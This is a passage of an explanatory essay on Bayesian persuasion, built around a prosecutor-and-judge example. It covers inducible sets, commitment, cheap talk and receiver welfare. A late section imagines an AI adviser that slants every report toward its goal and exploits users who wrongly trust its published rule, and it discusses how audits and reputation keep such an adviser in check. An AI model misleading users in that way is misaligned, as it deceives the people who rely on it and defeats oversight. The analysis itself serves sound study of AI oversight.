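The fourth number averages the gain over goals. Suppose a conviction is worth w to the sender and an acquittal 0, with w drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. At a prior of 0.3, a sender with positive w gains 0.6w. A sender with negative w already gets the acquittals he wants, so he gains nothing. Since w is positive half the time and then averages 1/2, the average gain is 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.15.

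| Prior | Value for convictions | Gain for convictions | Range of conviction rates | Goal-averaged gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 to 0.98 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.05 |

The last column is always a quarter of the width of the range. If the default conviction rate is d and the range runs from l to h, senders with positive w gain w(h − d) and senders with negative w gain |w|(d − l). Averaging gives (h − l)/4, and d cancels. The width is easier to interpret because it is a difference between two probabilities, whereas the averaged gain doubles if all the payoffs double. But the width is only defined when there is a single rate to measure. If the judge could also choose among several sentences, there would be no single rate, but the average over goals would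 still make sense.

### Ties and accommodating judges

The gain drops at a prior of 0.5 because the judge's default action changes there. The rule for ties, which *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) calls a standard assumption in the literature, only decides which side of the drop 0.5 itself falls on. If the judge acquitted in a tie instead, the prosecutor could gain almost 1 at 0.5, but he would still gain nothing at 0.51, where she convicts under either rule.

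The value has no such drop. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI sender that knows a string of bits and wants a human to guess 1 for as many of them as possible. The human wants to guess correctly. With one bit, this is the prosecutor's problem. For longer strings, they prove that a small change in the prior changes the sender's value by at most a fixed multiple of that change, as long as no state is too improbable. The drop in the gain therefore comes entirely from the payoff we subtract.

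Ties cause a subtler problem for the goal-averaged gain. At exactly 0.5, a judge who favours the sender in a tie would convict for one sender and acquit for another, so every sender would get his favourite verdict by default and the average gain would be zero. The table therefore uses one default action for all goals. The choice of action doesn't affect the average gain, since d cancels.

The gain also behaves oddly when the judge is sympathetic to the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that bringing the receiver's preferences closer to the sender's never lowers the sender's value but can lower his gain. With a prior of 0.3, lowering the judge's threshold for conviction from 0.5 to 0.4 raises both the prosecutor's value and his gain to 0.75. At a threshold of 0.25, she convicts everyone without his help, so his value is 1 and his gain is zero. His gain is therefore the same with this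 judge as with one who ignores him. The range differs between the two judges, because he could still use evidence of innocence to lower this judge's conviction rate to about 7 percent.

### A judge he has already convinced

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that an optimal signal leaves the sender no gain from further persuasion at any posterior it produces. If some gain remained at a posterior, the sender could have included a further investigation there from the start and done better. After the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge either believes in guilt with probability 0.5 and convicts, or is certain of innocence. The prosecutor's remaining gain is zero in both cases. Measuring his influence by that gain would therefore give zero, although his investigation has raised the conviction rate from 0 to 60 percent.

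The range has the same average width after the investigation as before it, so it does not measure his success either. When the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, he could still produce any conviction rate from 0 to 1. When she is certain of innocence, he can produce only 0. The average width is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The width measures what he could do next, including persuading her to acquit where she would now convict. If he had disclosed the whole truth instead, she would be certain in every case and the width would be zero.

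POWER and empowerment are also forward-looking, since both rate a position by what can follow from it. Measuring past influence requires knowing what the receiver would have believed without the sender. If the original prior of 0.3 is on record, an observer can compare the actual conviction rate of 60 percent with the 0 percent expected without the prosecutor. If it is not, the observer cannot distinguish a judge whom the prosecutor persuaded from one who reached the same belief on her own.

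### The inducible set

The same conviction rate can come from different mixes of guilty and innocent defendants. To track the mix, let x be the probability that a defendant is guilty and convicted, and y the probability that he is innocent and convicted. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, he is guilty and acquitted with probability 0.3 − x, and innocent and acquitted with probability 0.7 − y. The pair (x, y) therefore determines the joint distribution of guilt and verdict. The inducible set contains every such distribution that some signal can produce.

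Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, find this set before they ask what the sender wants. They treat each message as a recommended action that the receiver must be willing to follow, a condition called obedience. (With several players, each must be willing to follow her own recommendation, given what she expects the others to do.) The judge has two obedience conditions:

- When the recommendation is to convict, guilt must be at least as likely as innocence, so x ≥ y.
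- When it is to acquit, innocence must be at least as likely as guilt, so 0.7 − y ≥ 0.3 − x.

The second condition follows from the first, because it only requires y to be at most x + 0.4. Since x cannot exceed 0.3, the inducible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0.3). With no information, the judge acquits everyone, which gives (0, 0). With full disclosure, she convicts exactly the guilty, which gives (0.3, 0). With the prosecutor's best investigation, she convicts all the guilty and an equal number of innocent people, which gives (0.3, 0.3).

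Bergemann and Morris draw the same kind of triangle for a government that wants a firm to invest, and its corners also correspond to no information, full information and partial information. They point out that the triangle does not depend on the government's goal, so it is natural to measure the triangle when nobody knows what the sender wants.

Someone who knows who is guilty and enters the verdict himself can reach any point in a rectangle 0.3 wide and 0.7 high. The prosecutor's triangle has an area of 0.045, about 21 percent of the rectangle's 0.21. He cannot reach the corner (0, 0.7), where every innocent defendant is convicted and every guilty one goes free, because the judge would have to convict people she knew were more likely innocent than guilty.

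A forger who has the court's seal but does not know who is guilty can reach far fewer outcomes. He can only convict some fraction of all defendants, so his outcomes lie on the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.7). Of these, only (0, 0) is in the prosecutor's triangle.

The triangle of outcomes the sender can choose from changes smoothly as the prior passes 0.5. At 0.49 its corners are (0, 0), (0.49, 0) and (0.49, 0.49), and at 0.51 they are (0.02, 0), (0.51, 0) and (0.51, 0.49). The gain drops because the default outcome jumps from the first corner to the last.

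Replacing messages with recommendations assumes that the receiver maximises an expected payoff. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) drops this assumption and lets her payoff from an action depend on her beliefs in a nonlinear way, for example because she dislikes uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples there are four equally likely states, and she acts only if any single one of the first three has a probability of at least 2/3. The sender uses a different message for each of the first three states, and in state 4 he picks one of these messages at random. Each message then makes one state 3/4 likely, so she always acts. If he merged the three messages into a single recommendation to act, she would learn nothing and refuse. With only two messages, he could get her to act at most 3/8 of the time.

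Anunrojwong and colleagues still work with joint distributions of state and action, but they require the average belief behind a recommendation to be a mixture of beliefs that each justify the action, rather than to justify it directly. In the example, the prior does not justify acting, but it is a mixture of three beliefs that do. The sender's problem is still to choose the best point in a convex set.

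### The value as a support function

Any goal the sender might have about verdicts and guilt corresponds to two numbers. Let α be what he gets from convicting a guilty defendant instead of acquitting him, and β what he gets from convicting an innocent one instead of acquitting him. Compared with acquitting everyone, his expected payoff at the point (x, y) is αx + βy. His persuasion value is the maximum of this expression over the triangle. A linear expression always has a maximum at a corner, so the value is

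max(0, 0.3α, 0.3α + 0.3β)

A set's support function gives the maximum of αx + βy over the set for every α and β. This function is enough to reconstruct any closed convex set, because each goal gives a straight line that the set touches but does not cross. Knowing the persuasion value for every goal at one prior is therefore the same as knowing the inducible set. Concavification instead fixes the goal and gives the value at every prior.

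| Goal | α | β | Trusted prosecutor | Forger who knows who is guilty | Forger who does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Convict only the guilty | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Convict the innocent, ignore the guilty | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Convict the innocent, free the guilty | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Acquit everyone | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

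In the second row, the prosecutor's goal is the same as the judge's, and he can achieve it as well by persuasion as by force. In the fourth row, his goal is the opposite of hers, and the trusted prosecutor gets nothing, since he can get an innocent person convicted only if he also gives her enough guilty ones to convict. The single value of 0.6 in the prosecutor's original problem doesn't show how much more he can achieve when his goal matches hers than when it opposes hers.

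Bergemann and Morris describe finding the set and then maximising over it as two steps of a linear program, a problem with linear constraints and a linear objective. This approach can work where concavification gives no solution, but the program can become large. In Yachbes and Tardos's model, ten bits give 1,024 states and 1,024 possible guesses, so the joint distribution has more than a million entries.

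With their bounds, one can estimate the value without solving such a program. Suppose each of ten bits is 1 with probability 0.3, so the human would guess 0 for every bit by default. The sender can get at most 0.6 guesses of 1 per bit, or 6 in total, and achieves this if the bits are independent. If correlations make this impossible, the sender can draw a decoy string from the prior and show the human both strings without saying which is real. The human then considers each string equally likely to be real and is willing to guess 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. This happens with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 per bit, so the value is at least 5.1 however the bits are correlated.

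### A persuasion counterpart of POWER

An agent's optimal value in a Markov decision process is also a support function. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that it spends in each state taking each action. The value of a policy is the reward for each state and action, weighted by these shares and divided by 1 − γ. Because this is linear in the shares, the optimal value is a maximum of a linear function over all the occupancy measures the agent can produce, and these form a convex set. Oberman calls POWER "the prior-averaged support function", where the prior is the distribution over reward functions. (This leaves aside the correction for the current state's reward and the rescaling.)

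For example, a very patient agent that can settle in either of two states can divide its time between them in any proportion. The larger of the two rewards is 2/3 on average, which is the POWER score given earlier for this agent.

Taking the same average over an inducible set gives a counterpart of POWER for persuasion. For example, suppose the rewards for the four combinations of guilt and verdict are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the judge acquits whatever she learns, the expected reward is 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 1/2. If the sender knows who is guilty and chooses the verdicts himself, he picks the better of two rewards for each defendant and averages 2/3.

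The trusted prosecutor falls between them. His average is 1/2 plus 0.3 times the average of max(0, α, α + β), where α and β are now each the difference between two uniform draws. If b is the larger of 0 and β, averaging over α gives b + (1 − b)³/6, and averaging this over β gives 17/60. His score is therefore 1/2 + 0.3 × 17/60 = 0.585.

In the earlier calculations of POWER, the trusted prosecutor and the forger both scored 2/3 because the modeller assumed that the judge followed every report. Here she follows a recommendation only when the evidence supports it. Having to convince her lowers the prosecutor's score, averaged over goals, from 0.667 to 0.585.

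As with a single goal, subtracting the average payoff without any information removes what the forger achieves by force. This leaves 0.085 for the trusted prosecutor and zero for both the ignored prosecutor and the forger. The averaged gain therefore passes the same test as the gain for a single goal, and it doesn't have the drop at a prior of 0.5. With this distribution over goals, the averaged gain is 17/60 × min(p, 1 − p) at every prior p.

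The number still depends on the distribution over goals. It is 0.15 when only the conviction rate matters and w is uniform between −1 and 1, and 0.085 with four independent rewards. Neither distribution is obviously right.

### Blackwell's order

The judge may have evidence of her own. Economists and statisticians compare bodies of evidence using an order that David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s. One signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second, where the noise may depend on the message but not on the true state. Full disclosure is more informative than the prosecutor's best investigation in this sense, because changing each "innocent" result to "guilty" with probability 3/7 reproduces his investigation.

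Blackwell proved that the first signal is more informative in this sense exactly when every decision maker, whatever her payoffs, does at least as well with it as with the second. If the second signal is a noisy version of the first, anyone who has the first can add the noise herself and do whatever she would have done with the second. The converse is harder to prove.

A sender has less control over a better-informed receiver. Bergemann and Morris (2016) report in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* that giving the receiver more information in Blackwell's sense shrinks the inducible set or leaves it unchanged in every decision problem. Conversely, a signal that has this effect in every decision problem must be more informative. The sender could already have given the receiver any information he liked, so evidence she has anyway adds nothing to his options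 and stops him from withholding it.

They illustrate this with a regulator who wants to stop a depositor from withdrawing her money from a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Staying costs her 1 if the bank is insolvent and earns her 0.9 if it is solvent. If she has no information of her own, the regulator can prevent all withdrawals when the bank is solvent and limit them to 10 percent of cases when it is insolvent. If she has a private indication that is right 70 percent of the time, the lowest withdrawal rate he can achieve when the bank is insolvent is 43 percent. This assumes that he knows her indication. If he has to get her to reveal it, he can prevent fewer withdrawals.

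Now suppose the judge also hears a witness who is right 80 percent of the time, and the prosecutor knows what the witness said. At a prior of 0.3, 24 percent of all defendants are guilty and accused by the witness, and 14 percent are innocent and accused. The judge would convict these 38 percent without any evidence from the prosecutor. The prosecutor can now produce conviction rates only between 10 and 50 percent, and the corners of the inducible set move to (0.1, 0), (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0.2).

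The sides of the triangle that meet at the full-disclosure corner shrink from 0.3 to 0.2. These lengths are the judge's error rates without the sender. She wrongly acquits 30 percent of defendants when there is no witness, and gets 14 + 6 = 20 percent wrong when there is one. In this simple case, where the judge minds both kinds of error equally, the range of conviction rates is always twice as wide as her error rate without the sender, so his control over her is proportional to that error rate.

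A witness who is right less than 70 percent of the time would not change the judge's verdict at this prior, so the triangle would stay the same. Bergemann and Morris find a similar result in the investment example, where the set is the same whether a firm's private signal is 50 or 60 percent accurate.

The gain for one goal can rise when the inducible set shrinks. The 80 percent witness shrinks the set but raises the gain for a sender who wants acquittals from 0 to 0.28, because there are now convictions for him to prevent. The average gain over w, however, falls from 0.15 to 0.10. This is another reason to prefer a measure that covers many goals to the gain for any one of them.

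### Comparing senders without a distribution over goals

Inducible sets also allow senders to be compared without a distribution over goals. One sender has at least as much control as another if his set contains the other's, which is equivalent to having at least as high a persuasion value for every goal. A larger set can never have a lower maximum. Conversely, if the second sender could reach a point outside the first sender's set, a straight line would separate that point from the set, and the second sender would do better at a goal whose payoff is constant along that line and rises toward the point.

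Oberman uses the same comparison for agents in a Markov decision process and calls it a Blackwell-type order. One position gives an agent at least as much power as another if the agent can produce every occupancy measure from the first that it can produce from the second. Any score that never falls when the achievable set grows must agree with this order. The goal-averaged persuasion value and the width of the range are both such scores.

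By this standard, the prosecutor has more control over a judge with no evidence of her own than over one with the 80 percent witness. A forger who knows who is guilty has more control over verdicts than either prosecutor. But the standard does not rank a forger who lacks this knowledge against the trusted prosecutor, because only the forger can get everyone convicted and only the prosecutor can get exactly the guilty convicted. Oberman illustrates the same problem with a wealthy person who cannot leave home and a poor person who can go anywhere.

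Two senders who use only persuasion can also form such a pair. Suppose one prosecutor has a fingerprint test that incriminates half of the guilty and none of the innocent. Another has an alibi check that incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. Each may add noise to his results before the judge sees them. Neither test is a noisy version of the other, because only fingerprints can prove guilt and only alibis can prove innocence.

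With alibis, the prosecutor can reach a conviction rate of 60 percent, but half of the people the judge convicts will always be innocent. With fingerprints, he can get 15 percent of defendants convicted without convicting anyone innocent. If he mixes in some of the other defendants until half of those convicted are innocent, he reaches about 38 percent. The inducible set for fingerprints is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.15, 0) and about (0.19, 0.19), while the set for alibis is the line from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.3), so neither set contains the other.

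A distribution over goals would settle the comparison, but the result depends on the distribution chosen. If only the conviction rate matters and w is uniform between −1 and 1, the alibi check scores 0.15 and the fingerprint test about 0.10. If most of the weight is on convicting the guilty and sparing the innocent, the fingerprint test scores higher.

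## How much of the value depends on commitment

The persuasion value and the inducible set assume commitment, meaning that the sender cannot misreport the result of his signal and the receiver knows which signal he chose. Suppose the prosecutor runs his best investigation but is not legally required to report the outcome truthfully. Whenever the result is "innocent", he would rather report "guilty", since only that report brings convictions. The judge can work this out, so she learns nothing from a report of "guilty" and acquits everyone. The prosecutor's conviction rate falls from 60 percent to zero, although his evidence, his goal and the judge's preferences have not changed.

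### What can hold a sender to his signal

Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the commitment assumption is strong, and they describe settings where it is a reasonable approximation. In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and prosecutors already have every reason to disclose evidence against the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A soft-drink company can run a taste test in public, so customers see both the test and the result. Kamenica adds the case of a school that knows every student's ability before it sets its grading policy. If there are many students and the policy is public, the school has the commitment the theory needs.

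When the sender has no way to commit, the persuasion value is still useful as an upper bound. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender's gain in any other communication game is at most the persuasion gain. How far his gain falls below that bound depends on what he can say without proof.

### Cheap talk and provable evidence

In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the sender knows the state and can send any message without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. Having more messages to choose from would not help the prosecutor. If two messages led to different conviction rates, he would always send the one with the higher rate, whether or not the defendant was guilty. So every message he uses must lead to the same conviction rate. The judge's belief in the defendant's guilt averages 0.3 across these messages, so after at least one of them it is 0.3 or lower and she acquits.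 She must therefore acquit after all of them.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied a sender who may withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Suppose the prosecutor knows who is guilty and can prove it. He proves guilt whenever he can, so the judge takes silence as a sign of innocence. She therefore convicts 30 percent of defendants, the same as under full disclosure and half of what he could get with commitment. His knowledge hurts him because he can't credibly claim to have stopped investigating at a convenient point.

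If the prosecutor can publicly choose how much to find out, he regains the full 60 percent conviction rate. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who publicly chooses his signal and privately sees the result achieves the same outcomes as one with full commitment, even if he can hide the result, as long as he cannot falsify it. A judge who knows that the prosecutor ran the test but hears nothing about the result can assume that it favoured the defendant.

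*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) lets the sender gather evidence in secret as well, and restricts only what he can claim given what he found. He can gain only if some message would raise his payoff above the default even when the receiver reads it in the least favourable way. In the prosecutor example, suppose an official will certify that the probability of guilt is at least c, without saying how far above c it is. The judge assumes it is exactly c, because a prosecutor who wants convictions will collect just enough evidence to qualify.

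- If c is 0.5, he convicts 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent.
- If c is 0.75, he convicts 40 percent.
- If the official certifies only certain guilt, he convicts 30 percent. Escudé finds that a rule of this type is best for the receiver, because the sender then learns the whole truth and reveals it.
- If c is 0.49, he convicts nobody. The judge reads the certificate as 0.49 and acquits.

A standard of proof that is slightly too lax for the judge is therefore worse for the prosecutor than a very strict one. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Stewart, 2025) studies a related model in which the receiver is uncertain how many experiments the sender could run, so she may not know whether he has hidden some. Under general conditions, the sender still gets his full-commitment payoff. In both models, provable results substitute for a publicly announced signal.

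### The quasiconcave envelope

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives an exact formula for what a sender can get by cheap talk when he cares only about what the receiver does. It starts from the requirement that stopped the prosecutor, that every message in use must bring the sender the same payoff. With commitment, the sender can join any two points on the graph of v̂ with a straight line, but with cheap talk the line must be horizontal.

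A function is quasiconcave if, between any two beliefs, it never falls below the lower of its values at those two beliefs, so it can rise and then fall but not fall and then rise. The quasiconcave envelope of v̂ is the smallest quasiconcave function that lies on or above v̂. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that its height at the prior is the most the sender can get by cheap talk. Every concave function is quasiconcave, so this envelope never lies above the concavification V. The difference between the two at the prior is the value of commitment.

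The prosecutor's v̂ never decreases, so it is its own quasiconcave envelope, and it equals 0 at the prior of 0.3. Since V is 0.6 there, commitment accounts for his entire gain.

Other senders keep part of the value without commitment. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, reform 2 or neither. One reform is good and the other bad, with equal probability, and she is willing to pass a reform only if she is at least 3/4 sure that it is the good one. The think tank gets 1 if she passes reform 1, 2 if she passes reform 2 and 0 if she passes neither. If she always believed its recommendations, it would always recommend reform 2. In equilibrium, it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 then makes her exactly 3/4 sure, so she is indifferent and passes it half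 of the time. Either recommendation is therefore worth 1 to the think tank, which has no reason to depart from this strategy.

With commitment, the same signal would bring the think tank 5/3, because the lawmaker could follow every recommendation. Without commitment, she has to refuse half of the recommendations for reform 2 to keep the think tank honest. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* reports a general result by Kamenica and Lin (2025) that, except for special payoffs, a sender who has to randomise in all his best cheap-talk equilibria would gain from commitment.

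A seller who doesn't mind which product he sells may lose nothing by being unable to commit to what he tells the buyer. Suppose he has two products, and the buyer's values for each product and for her alternative to buying are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Only she knows the value of her alternative. If she learns nothing about the products, each is worth 1/2 to her on average and she buys half of the time. If he names the better product, it is worth 2/3 on average and she buys two thirds of the time. He has no reason to lie, and by Lipnowski and Ravid's test for this kind of seller, commitment could not raise his sales further. But they also show that with finitely many states and actions, the sender would gain from commitment at almost every prior unless he already gets the best payoff any belief could bring him.

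The same comparison can be made for the gain averaged over goals. As before, let α and β be what the prosecutor gets from convicting a guilty and an innocent defendant, compared with acquitting them, and suppose that the judge knows both numbers. If α is positive and β is negative, the prosecutor and the judge want the same verdicts, so she can believe him and he gains 0.3α. With any other signs, he gains nothing by cheap talk. For the four independent uniform rewards used earlier, the positive part of α averages 1/6, and β is negative with probability 1/2. The average gain by cheap talk is 0.3 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 0.025, compared with 0.085 under commitment. Commitment accounts for about 70 percent of the 0.085, and the rest comes from goals on which the prosecutor and the judge agree.

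### Reports that are honest most of the time

Real senders usually fall between full commitment and none. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model this in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* with a single number, χ. The sender announces an official reporting rule, and with probability χ the message follows it. Otherwise the sender learns the state and picks whatever message he likes. The receiver sees the message but not whether it followed the rule.

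With probability 1 − χ, the prosecutor is free to choose his report, and he then reports "guilty". So at least 0.7 × (1 − χ) of all defendants are innocent but reported guilty. The judge convicts on a "guilty" report only if at least half of the defendants who get one are guilty. Since only 30 percent of all defendants are guilty, she convicts only if 0.7 × (1 − χ) is at most 0.3, which requires χ to be at least 4/7, or about 57 percent.

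When χ is at least 4/7, the prosecutor loses nothing, because he can make the official investigation more accurate to compensate for his own tampering. With full commitment, the official test incriminates 3/7 of innocent defendants. At χ = 0.8 he lowers this to 2/7, and his tampering brings the total back to 3/7. At χ = 4/7 the official test has to be perfect. Below 4/7 even a perfect test can't offset the tampering, and his conviction rate drops from 60 percent to zero.

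The required credibility depends on how much persuading the judge needs. With prior μ₀ and threshold t, where μ₀ is below t, the same calculation gives

χ ≥ 1 − [μ₀/(1 − μ₀)] × [(1 − t)/t]

If the prior probability of guilt is 0.49 and the judge convicts at 0.5, the prosecutor can tamper with 96 percent of the reports and still get the 98 percent conviction rate he would get with full commitment. If the prior is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.9, he can tamper with only about 5 percent of the reports and still get his full-commitment rate of one third.

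In the general solution, all the messages the sender would choose when free to must bring him the same payoff, as in cheap talk, and no other message can bring him more, or he would choose it instead. Lipnowski and colleagues therefore cap v̂ at this payoff and concavify the capped function to find what the remaining messages are worth. They prove that a sudden collapse like the prosecutor's occurs at some prior and some χ in every problem where the receiver, if she knew the truth, would deny the sender his best outcome in at least one state.

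The collapse rarely happens at χ = 1. The full-commitment value survives a small chance of tampering as long as the sender can get his favourite action without ruling out any state. The prosecutor can do this because the judge convicts at a belief of 0.5, which leaves both guilt and innocence possible. If the judge convicts only when she is certain of guilt, he can't get a conviction without ruling out innocence. Full commitment then gives him a conviction rate of 30 percent, but any chance of tampering, however small, reduces it to zero.

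Some losses are more gradual. In their main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and has the central bank report on the economy. Expected investment is 3/2 when χ is at least 3/4, falls to 4/3 as χ falls to 2/3, and drops to 1 below that, which is what the firm would invest without a report.

The results extend to tampering that is more likely in some states than in others. For the prosecutor, only tampering in innocent defendants' cases matters, since the report on a guilty defendant is "guilty" with or without tampering. Someone who checks his work should therefore look at the cases where the truth would hurt him.

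Checking individual cases may not be necessary. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study the case where outsiders can see only how often the sender uses each message. They call a signal credible if the sender can't profit from tampering that leaves these frequencies unchanged, and they show that every signal is credible when his payoff doesn't depend on the state. Suppose everyone can see that the prosecutor reports "guilty" in 60 percent of cases. Swapping the reports of two defendants wouldn't change the number of convictions, so he has no reason to do it, and he still wins convictions in 60 percent of cases.

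The prosecutor has no positive reason to follow the rule, either. If he gets even a little more from convicting an innocent defendant than a guilty one, he will swap reports between them until most of the people he reports as guilty are innocent. The judge will then ignore his reports. Public report frequencies are therefore a good substitute for commitment only if the sender is indifferent to the facts.

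### An experiment on rules and commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested these predictions with human subjects in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. They varied how far the sender could commit and whether the rules of communication made his information verifiable.

In theory, greater commitment should make unverifiable reports more informative and verifiable ones less informative, as the prosecutor's case shows. With no commitment, the judge learns nothing from unverifiable reports and everything from verifiable ones. With full commitment, the prosecutor makes her equally well informed whether or not his reports are verifiable. If they are verifiable, he proves the innocence of 4/7 of the innocent defendants and stays silent about everyone else, and the judge convicts when he is silent.

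Fréchette and colleagues found that subjects responded to commitment in line with the main qualitative predictions, but the amounts were off. Some senders communicated too much when information was verifiable and too little when it was not, which left a gap between the two cases that the theory does not predict. Fréchette and colleagues attribute this to a form of "commitment blindness". One would expect this pattern from people who behave as if they had less commitment than they do.

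The prosecutor would win fewer convictions if he told the judge too little or too much. If he tells her too little, her belief that the defendant is guilty stays below 0.5 even after a "guilty" report, and she acquits. If he tells her too much, his conviction rate falls towards the 30 percent he would get under full disclosure. The persuasion value is what a sender could get by using his commitment perfectly, and the experiment suggests that some people use it imperfectly.

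### Whether an AI adviser can commit

When an AI system answers questions for a user who then makes a decision, its weights seem to be an unusually strong form of commitment. These are the numbers, set in training, that determine its answers, and they stay the same between conversations until the developer updates them. A human prosecutor can change his mind after seeing a test result, but fixed weights settle in advance how the system will respond to every result, or at least the odds of each response.

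But fixed weights don't guarantee a rule whose reports anyone should believe. If a system works out in each conversation which answer best serves its goal, and that goal is convictions, then its weights fix a policy of reporting "guilty" every time. A judge who understands this will ignore the report, as she would ignore a prosecutor engaged in cheap talk. The persuasion value applies only if the weights implement a rule like the prosecutor's 3/7 test even when breaking it would bring another conviction.

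The judge must also know the rule, and nobody can simply read an AI system's policy off its weights. A developer can publish a description of how it intends the system to behave. This description resembles the official report in the model of Lipnowski and colleagues, with χ as the probability that an answer follows it. If users judge χ correctly, the 4/7 threshold applies. The analogy is imperfect because, in the model, whether the sender can tamper is drawn independently of the state for a single report, whereas a flawed AI system may give bad answers to everyone until the developer replaces it. The arithmetic is the same for one user with one question, but a user who later learned the truth in many cases could find out whether her version was flawed.

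If users overestimate χ, even the ceiling fails. A judge who believes in the published 3/7 rule will convict on every "guilty" report, so a system that always reports "guilty" gets a conviction rate of 100 percent. The persuasion value limits what a sender can do to a receiver whose expectations about him are right. (Receivers who misread the signal itself cause a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

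Repeated use could replace formal commitment, since a system that misleads people may lose their trust. Lipnowski and Ravid summarise work by James Best and Daniel Quigley on a long-lived sender who faces a series of short-lived receivers. With reputation alone, the sender can credibly reveal only partitional information, in which each state always leads to the same message. The prosecutor could then reveal only everything or nothing, so he would win convictions in at most 30 percent of cases. His 3/7 test is hard to enforce by reputation because it allows either report for an innocent defendant, so no single such case can prove that he broke the rule. Best and Quigley also find that a well-designed mediator can restore the full-commitment outcome for a patient sender.

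AI advisers have some advantages in making commitments credible, because their strategies can be easier to observe than a human's. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) assumes that, at the end of each round, both players can essentially observe the other's full strategy, including how they would have acted in other circumstances. A judge would struggle to observe this much about a human prosecutor. An auditor with access to an AI system can come closer by running the same version on thousands of cases with known answers, including many copies of the same case. The repeated cases could let the auditor check even a randomised rule, provided that the system answers test cases the way it answers real ones.

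Frequent updates weaken both reputation and audits, because a good record is evidence mainly about the version that earned it. Users would then have to trust the developer to preserve the rule from one version to the next. The developer has a lasting reputation, but it may have its own reasons to change the rule.

The table applies these cases to an AI adviser in the prosecutor's position, with a prior of 0.3 and a goal of convictions.

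| Adviser's situation | Conviction rate |
|---|---|
| It picks each answer to serve its goal, and the judge knows this | 0 |
| It knows who is guilty, and the judge can verify proof of guilt | 0.3 |
| It relies on its reputation with one-time users, without a mediator | at most 0.3 |
| It follows its published rule with a known probability below 4/7 | 0 |
| It follows its published rule with a known probability of 4/7 or more | up to 0.6 |
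| An auditor publishes how often it gives each answer | up to 0.6 |
| The judge wrongly believes that it follows the published rule | up to 1 |

A power score of 0.6 would be too high for some of these advisers and too low for the last. It would be most accurate for advisers that people have good reason to trust. This makes the measure harder to use for keeping AI systems in check. An audit that holds the adviser to its published rule can raise its score from 0 to 0.6, because the judge can now rely on what it tells her. If the auditor also made the adviser disclose everything it knew, the conviction rate would be 0.3, and the judge would never convict an innocent person.

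## What persuasion does to the receiver's welfare and goals

The prosecutor's best investigation leads the judge to convict 60 percent of defendants, half of whom are innocent. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for each just verdict and 0 for each unjust one, and by that standard she does exactly as well with his investigation as without it. No other investigation could make her do worse than she would with none.

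### Why free information cannot lower her payoff

Call the receiver's default action a₀. After any message s, she takes the action that is best under her posterior μ_s, so she expects at least as much as a₀ would give her:

her expected payoff after s ≥ sum over ω of μ_s(ω) u(a₀, ω)

We average both sides over the messages. The posteriors average to the prior, so the right-hand side becomes the sum of μ₀(ω) u(a₀, ω) over ω, which is her expected payoff with no information. The left-hand side is her expected payoff with the signal, which is therefore at least as high. She can always ignore the message and take her default action, so she departs from it only when she expects to gain.

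Philosophers and statisticians know this result from I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

For the judge, the figures are:

- With no information, she acquits everyone and is right about the 70 percent who are innocent.
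- With the prosecutor's best investigation, she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty and acquits 40 percent who are innocent, so she is again right 70 percent of the time.
- With full disclosure, she is right 100 percent of the time.

The prosecutor's investigation is worth nothing to the judge because it never gives her a strict reason to change her verdict. When she acquits, she does what she would have done by default, and when she convicts, she is indifferent between the two verdicts. Persuasion is also worth nothing to the receiver whenever she has two actions, the sender always wants the one she would not take by default, and he can make her exactly indifferent between them.

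In Kamenica and Gentzkow's commercial example, a firm offers a trial of its product to a consumer who would not otherwise buy it. The best trial for the firm separates people for whom the product is clearly wrong from those who are just willing to buy. A car salesman might say that a car is unsuitable for some customers, which makes the others more willing to buy it. Those who buy expect to be no better off than if they had kept their money, so the firm captures the whole benefit of the information.

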